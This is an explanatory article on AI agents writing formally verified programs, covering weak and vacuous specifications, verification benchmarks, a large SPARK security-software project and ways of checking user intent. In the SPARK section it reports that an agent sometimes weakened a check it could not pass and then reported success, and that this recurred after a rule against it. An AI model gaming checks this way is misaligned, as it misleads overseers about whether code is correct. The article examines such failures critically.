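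Dafny breaks the argument into small claims (*proof obligations*) and gives them to a *solver*, a program that searches for a proof of each one. If the solver can't prove a claim, Dafny reports which one, and the agent can change the code or add an invariant. Verus does the same for Rust programs. In Lean, the agent usually writes the proof itself, and a small program checks every step.

### Correct proofs of wrong programs

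Now suppose that the only postcondition is that the result must not be negative. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Verified but Vacuous* to show how little a proof can guarantee. A program that ignores the list and always returns 0 meets this specification, so Dafny accepts it, even though the correct result for [5, 3, 7] is 7.

| Postcondition | A wrong result it allows for [5, 3, 7] |
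|---|---|
| The result is not negative | 0 |
| The result is in the list | 3 |
| No number in the list is larger than the result | 1,000 |
| The result is in the list, and no number in the list is larger | None |

The first postcondition, "The result is not negative", is also too strict for some lists. The largest number in [−5, −3] is −3, so a correct program would fail verification. The postcondition is neither *sound* nor *complete* as Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research defines those terms in *Intent Formalization* (2026), where a sound specification doesn't reject correct programs and a complete one rejects incorrect ones.

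A bad precondition can do as much harm. If the specification requires the input to be a list with exactly one number, a program that returns the first number will pass, and the proof doesn't cover longer lists.

### How well agents write proofs

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that they met those specifications. They call this *vericoding*, in contrast to vibe coding. Each model had five attempts at most of the tasks, and most solutions needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

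| Language | Tasks that at least one model solved | Tasks that the best single model solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% |
| Verus | 44.2% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% |

These results date from September 2025, and agents have since improved. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, June 2026) describes an agent that writes a program, reads Dafny's error messages and tries again, up to 20 times. The paper reports that the agent solved 92.7% of the tasks in DafnyBench, 6.5 percentage points above the best earlier result. But Bursuc and colleagues had already measured 89% for Claude Opus 4.1, so the real gain was probably smaller.

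DafnyBench is also easier than its name suggests. A model is given the code and the specification, and has to add only the hints that the verifier needs, such as invariants. AxDafny was also tested on 250 programming-contest problems where it had to write the program as well. It solved 56.4% of them, and 28% of the hardest. GPT-5.5, with a single attempt at each problem, solved 11.6%.

Many of the resulting programs were too slow to use. Breen and colleagues translated 127 of them, all for easy or medium problems, into Python and ran the contests' own tests. Only 38 passed, and the other 89 ran out of time or memory. The specifications required a correct answer but set no time limit, so the agent could choose slow methods that were easy to prove correct. Translating the programs into Python slowed them further.

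Proofs of larger programs rely on *lemmas*, smaller results that somebody has to find and prove first. The original proof of one short function, which checks that a list is in order and contains no number more than twice, needed 17 lemmas. Claude Opus 4.5 reportedly solved 93.9% of the tasks in a benchmark of real Rust projects, at an average cost of $13.65, but that benchmark provides the lemmas. In *SEVERUS*, Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026) removed the lemmas in stages until the agent was given none.

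With a budget of $5 per attempt, the strongest agent tested completed the final stage for 52 of 60 sampled targets. But it could reliably complete only 35% of all stages, because most stages belong to a few targets with very long proofs, and it failed mainly on those. So agents can now prove much ordinary code correct by themselves, but not yet the parts of large systems that took experts the most work.

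### Specifications for 500 real repairs

All these experiments start from a given specification. In practice, a firm has a request in ordinary language and a large existing program. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) studied that situation using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark whose tests accept some wrong code and reject some correct code.

For each task, AI agents wrote a formal specification of the repaired behaviour, a version of the repair in a language a verifier can handle, and a proof. A repair may call hundreds of other functions, so the agents described each one with *axioms*, statements that the proof takes as true. They tested the axioms by running the real functions on many inputs. The specification had to reject the original, faulty code, and other AI models tried to find wrong programs that it would accept.

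One task comes from a bug in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. It cut off part of some histograms because it calculated the chart's edges from a simplified set of points. The specification requires every point to lie within the edges and at least one point to lie on each edge. This is the largest-number problem again, except that it involves both the largest and the smallest number along each axis.

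Ma and colleagues then gave the 500 tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 under various conditions, using three verifiers. The table shows the share of tasks on which the model's changes passed the benchmark's hidden tests. If they ran a condition with more than one verifier, the figure is the average across those verifiers.

| What the agent had | Passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Only the description of the problem | 85.0% |
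| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 84.8% |
| The names of the files and functions to change | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 95.1% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

Passing the tests did not make a change correct. An AI auditor looked for inputs on which the agent's change behaved differently from the developers' own fix, and found them for 26.8% of the 500 tasks. Ma and colleagues describe this as about a quarter of the changes that passed. However, 15% of the changes had already failed the tests, so the share of passing changes is higher:

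26.8 ÷ 85.0 ≈ 32%.

Some of these differences may not matter, because a change can differ from the developers' fix and still fit the problem description.

A correct formal specification raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points. Knowing where to make the change accounts for 3 of these, and the rest of the specification accounts for the other 7. But the agents that wrote the specifications had seen the developers' fix and the hidden tests, and they strengthened the specifications until code that met them should pass those tests. A user who wrote a specification before the repair wouldn't have that information, so the benefit in practice would probably be smaller.

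The specification in structured English worked at least as well as the formal ones, so the extra information seems to have helped the agent pass the tests whether or not it was formal. But a verifier can check code against a formal specification. Almost all the changes that passed the tests with a formal specification also had a valid proof, and these covered 94.2% of all tasks. Changes made from English specifications could not be proved correct this way, and when the auditor searched them for differences from the developers' fix, the success rate fell from 97.8% to 80.0%.

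Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications can make up for what tests miss. However, the auditor searched only the changes that came without proofs. A fairer comparison would have the auditor search both groups.

The agent gained nothing from writing its own specification. The problem was the specifications rather than the proofs, because the success rate stayed at about 85% when Ma and colleagues also required a proof. Three AI auditors examined the specifications and found that the most common fault, in 42.5% of them, was leaving out part of what the task required. For example, an agent asked to add totals to invoices might specify the calculation perfectly but omit the requirement to print the total on the PDF. The next most common fault, in 13.1%, was rejecting correct behaviour.

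The reported results of this audit seem to contradict each other. On average, 56% of the agent's specifications passed it. Yet 51% failed among those that came with a successful repair, and 92% failed among those that came with an unsuccessful one. The figures come from two experiments. In the first, the agent only had to write a specification and a small program that met it. In the second, it had to repair the software in the same run. About 85% of those repairs succeeded, so the overall failure rate in the second experiment was roughly

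0.848 × 50.5% + 0.152 × 92.3% ≈ 57%.

The agent's specifications passed the audit 56% of the time when the agent had little else to do, but only about 43% of the time when it also had to repair the code.

Even in the second experiment, half of the specifications behind successful repairs failed the audit. The agent often wrote code that passed every test but gave it a specification that would also have allowed worse code. A person who read only the specification wouldn't know which parts of the code's behaviour the proof covered.

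For some code changes, such a specification has nothing to describe. Ma and colleagues tried their method on 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and it failed with every verifier on 22 of them, mostly because the change only renamed or moved code.

### Three meanings of "verified"

A company that advertises "verified" code may mean only that a verifier accepted it. Vempaty and colleagues recommend reporting three checks separately.

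| Check | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The verifier found no unproved obligation | The program may have no postcondition |
| Binding | A postcondition refers to a named definition in a separate specification | The definition may be too weak |
| Fidelity | The postcondition accepts sample right answers and rejects sample wrong ones | The samples may miss a requirement |

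Researchers rebuilt an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on each of 164 short problems. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition tied to a named definition.

Vempaty and colleagues warn against concluding that the other 98% of the proofs were empty. A postcondition that states "the result is twice the input" directly, without naming a definition, fails the binding check even though it fully specifies the function. The check would also pass a postcondition that names a definition true of every result, which doesn't constrain the function at all.

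Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked properties such as whether the loops end, but not whether the answers are right. The model may have copied this from an example without postconditions in the earlier system's instructions, so the figure describes that system better than it describes agents in general. The code was mostly good, and 92.6% of all attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests. The proofs added little reason to trust the code beyond those tests.

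The researchers' own system always ties its postconditions to a named definition, but 11.5% of its fully verified Rust programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. These failures could come from weak specifications, faulty tests or errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust. On the second benchmark, 1,316 programs had a proof and passed the tests, but only 535 of them (41%) had specifications that passed further checks. This again suggests that working code often comes with an inadequate specification.

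### Mistakes in experts' specifications

People also get specifications wrong. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 short programming problems, each with a human-written Lean specification. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI agents work through the benchmark, examined what went wrong, and concluded in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* that 80 of the 161 specifications were arguably faulty. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

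More than half of the faulty specifications (48) expressed an idea incorrectly in Lean. In 15 problems, the specification used "and" where it needed "if … then". Suppose the discount rule should be "if an order is at least €100, it costs 90% of its listed price". With "and", the rule becomes "the order is at least €100 and it costs 90% of its listed price", which no program can satisfy for an order of €50. Another 13 problems had descriptions with two reasonable readings, and the specification covered only one.

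Trying to prove a program correct exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. For 34 of the others, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification. Comparing each specification with a second one written independently from the same description revealed many more of the faults.

The agents did very well when they wrote their own specifications for these problems. Claude produced a reasonable specification, a program and a proof for 151 of the 157 solvable problems. Agents mostly judged whether the specifications were reasonable, although the researchers inspected Claude's work. The agents probably did so much better here than the agent in *SWE-Proof* because each problem concerned one short function with a written description. The agent in *SWE-Proof* had to find out which functions in a large program mattered.

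Other benchmarks besides CLEVER have such faults. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the tasks that models had solved, and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. Breen and colleagues found mismatches in 14 of their 250 specifications before releasing them. One was missing the rule against choosing the same object twice. If people who build verification benchmarks make these mistakes on small problems, a firm writing its first specification for its billing rules should expect to make them too.

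### A large collection of security software

Tobias Philipp, of the German security company secunet, had agents write and verify about 78,000 lines of security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. The software included encryption methods, programs for secure network connections and a chat client. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports that the verifier proved all 49,280 proof obligations.

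The total is a poor guide to what the proofs establish. For several basic building blocks, such as the AES encryption method, the verifier proved that the code computes the right result. For most modules, including every program that communicates over a network, it proved only that the code has no run-time errors, such as a number that grows too large for its storage or an attempt to read past the end of a list. A function could pass that check and still give wrong results, for example by always returning 0.

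The proofs all missed one fault. In SSH, a standard way to connect securely to another computer, both sides derive secret keys by combining several values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of the values. When Philipp connected the program to OpenSSH, the usual implementation, the opening exchange worked because it doesn't use the derived keys, but the first encrypted message failed. Nobody had specified the order, so the verifier couldn't check it.

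In another module, a function packed a message correctly for the smallest version of an encryption method but wrongly for the larger ones. Published test examples for the larger versions exposed the fault. The verifier couldn't measure timing either, so Philipp used separate tools to look for code whose running time might reveal a secret key.

The agent sometimes weakened a check it couldn't pass and then reported success. Human reviewers caught this, and Philipp added a rule against it, but the behaviour came back in another form. People who rely on proofs therefore need to confirm that the agent has left the checks intact.

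Philipp estimates that this work took 20 to 40 times less human effort than verifying comparable software by hand. The estimate rests on one module. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for similar code with a proof that it had no run-time errors. The agent needed about six hours of supervision:

240 ÷ 6 = 40.

He lowered this to 20 to allow for time spent on review and on preparing the agent's instructions. An experienced developer might have been much faster than the junior one, and the comparison doesn't cover proofs that code computes the right result, which are usually harder. The saving may well be large, but one comparison can't establish its size.

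### What every proof takes for granted

Each proof depends on facts that it doesn't establish.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The specification matches what people want | The firm's "discount" is really a voucher |
| Other code respects the preconditions | An unverified part of the program passes an empty list to the function that finds the largest number |
| Code outside the proof behaves as described | An operating system supplies predictable "random" numbers for secret keys |
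| The code that runs is the code in the proof | A compiler translates correct code into faulty machine instructions |
| The verifier and its settings are sound | A fault in the solver makes it accept a false claim |
| The specification covers every property that matters | The program is correct but far too slow |

In *SWE-Proof*, the verifiers checked a separate version of each repair rather than the Python code in the real project. The proofs therefore apply to the project's code only if both versions do the same thing. AI auditors judged whether they did and accepted 99.3% of the pairs they compared, but their verdicts are not proofs.

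Thousands of programs rely on the same compiler and checker, whereas each firm's specification is new and few people will ever read it. Industries could share some of the work of writing specifications, and Philipp suggests that the bodies that publish standards such as SSH should also publish machine-readable specifications. With such a specification, the proof would have failed on the swapped values. Shared specifications would help with encryption and network programs, but standards bodies can't specify how a particular firm wants to treat its vouchers.

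### Asking the person who knows

Lahiri proposes *intent formalization*, in which AI turns a request into statements that a machine can check. In his example, a prompt to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A model will pick one meaning, and the code will look fine either way.

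The statements need not all be full specifications. Lahiri describes four levels:

- Tests give the expected result for particular inputs.
- Checks inside the code stop the program or raise an alarm whenever a result breaks a rule.
- Formal specifications allow a verifier to prove that no input breaks a rule.
- Special-purpose languages describe a task so completely that a tool can generate correct code from the description.

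At the last level, a system called 3DGen has turned published standards into verified programs that read 20 network formats. Lahiri thinks a few well-chosen tests may be enough for most software, and would use stronger methods for code where faults could do serious damage.

At every level, somebody has to confirm that the specification is right, and Lahiri argues that only the user can. Developers can check code against a specification, but they have nothing equally reliable to check the specification against, because tests, comments and existing code are all imperfect records of what the user wanted. A machine can detect a conflict between a test and a specification, but it can't determine which one the user would choose.

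Machines can still do much of the preparation. GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats, but it did not require the result to include all the common elements. For [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it would accept an empty list as well as the right answer, [2, 3]. Expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong", but an automatic method found the flaw by altering correct answers and checking whether the specification rejected the altered answers.

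TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, uses machines to choose what to ask the user:

1. A model writes several programs for the same prompt.
2. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the programs give different results.
3. It shows the user one such input with a possible result, and asks whether the result is right.
4. It discards the programs that disagree with the user's answer.

For the billing function, one question from TiCoder might be whether €100 of goods with a €10 discount should come to €110 after tax. The firm's owner could answer without reading code or a formula, and the answer would settle whether the discount comes off before or after tax.

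In an experiment with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-generated code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder, and they found the work less demanding. This is encouraging, but the experiment was small and used short benchmark problems. The method also depends on the generated programs behaving differently from one another. If they all subtract the discount after tax, TiCoder won't prompt the user about it. Generating enough different versions of a large program would also be expensive.

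Brando Miranda, who works on formal methods at Stanford, is more optimistic about reading the formal statement. In *Asking the Right Question* (2026), he points out that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is too long for most people to check, but the theorem is one short sentence. If a machine checks the proof, a person only has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as that sentence. He adds that the reader must understand the formal statement, and that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof.

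The ratio is rarely so favourable in software. The specification of the largest-number function takes three lines and its working code about six. In the Matplotlib task, the formal specification is nearly as long as the code, and the reader also has to check an axiom. Reading specifications would save the most effort where the purpose is simple and the method is complicated, as in sorting, compression or encryption. It would save much less for billing rules, where most of the code is the firm's own exceptions.

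### Whether people judge specifications better than code

None of these studies measured whether people find more mistakes in a specification than in the code it describes. Researchers could test this with requests from real firms. For each request, an agent would produce code, a formal specification and a proof that the code meets the specification. In half the cases, the agent would have misunderstood the request or left something out, so the same mistake would appear in both the code and the specification. Participants would hear the request from someone at the firm, then have the same amount of time to decide whether the agent had got it right. One group would read the code, another would read the specification, and a third would only answer questions like TiCoder's.

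Many of the mistakes should be omissions, since those were the most common fault in *SWE-Proof* and may be the hardest to notice. A reader can compare each line of a specification with the request, but if the specification leaves out a rule about old tax rates, there is no line to check. The researchers should also include correct solutions, to see how often people reject them, and test ordinary developers separately from verification experts. With ten mistakes per person and a correlation of 0.1 between one person's results, about 67 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of mistakes found.

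In real work, the group with the code would also have to find ordinary coding errors that a proof rules out. So specifications could be better to read even if both groups noticed the same number of misunderstandings, provided the proof's other assumptions held. If the group that answered questions did best, firms could leave the formal specification to the machine and show people examples of what it means.
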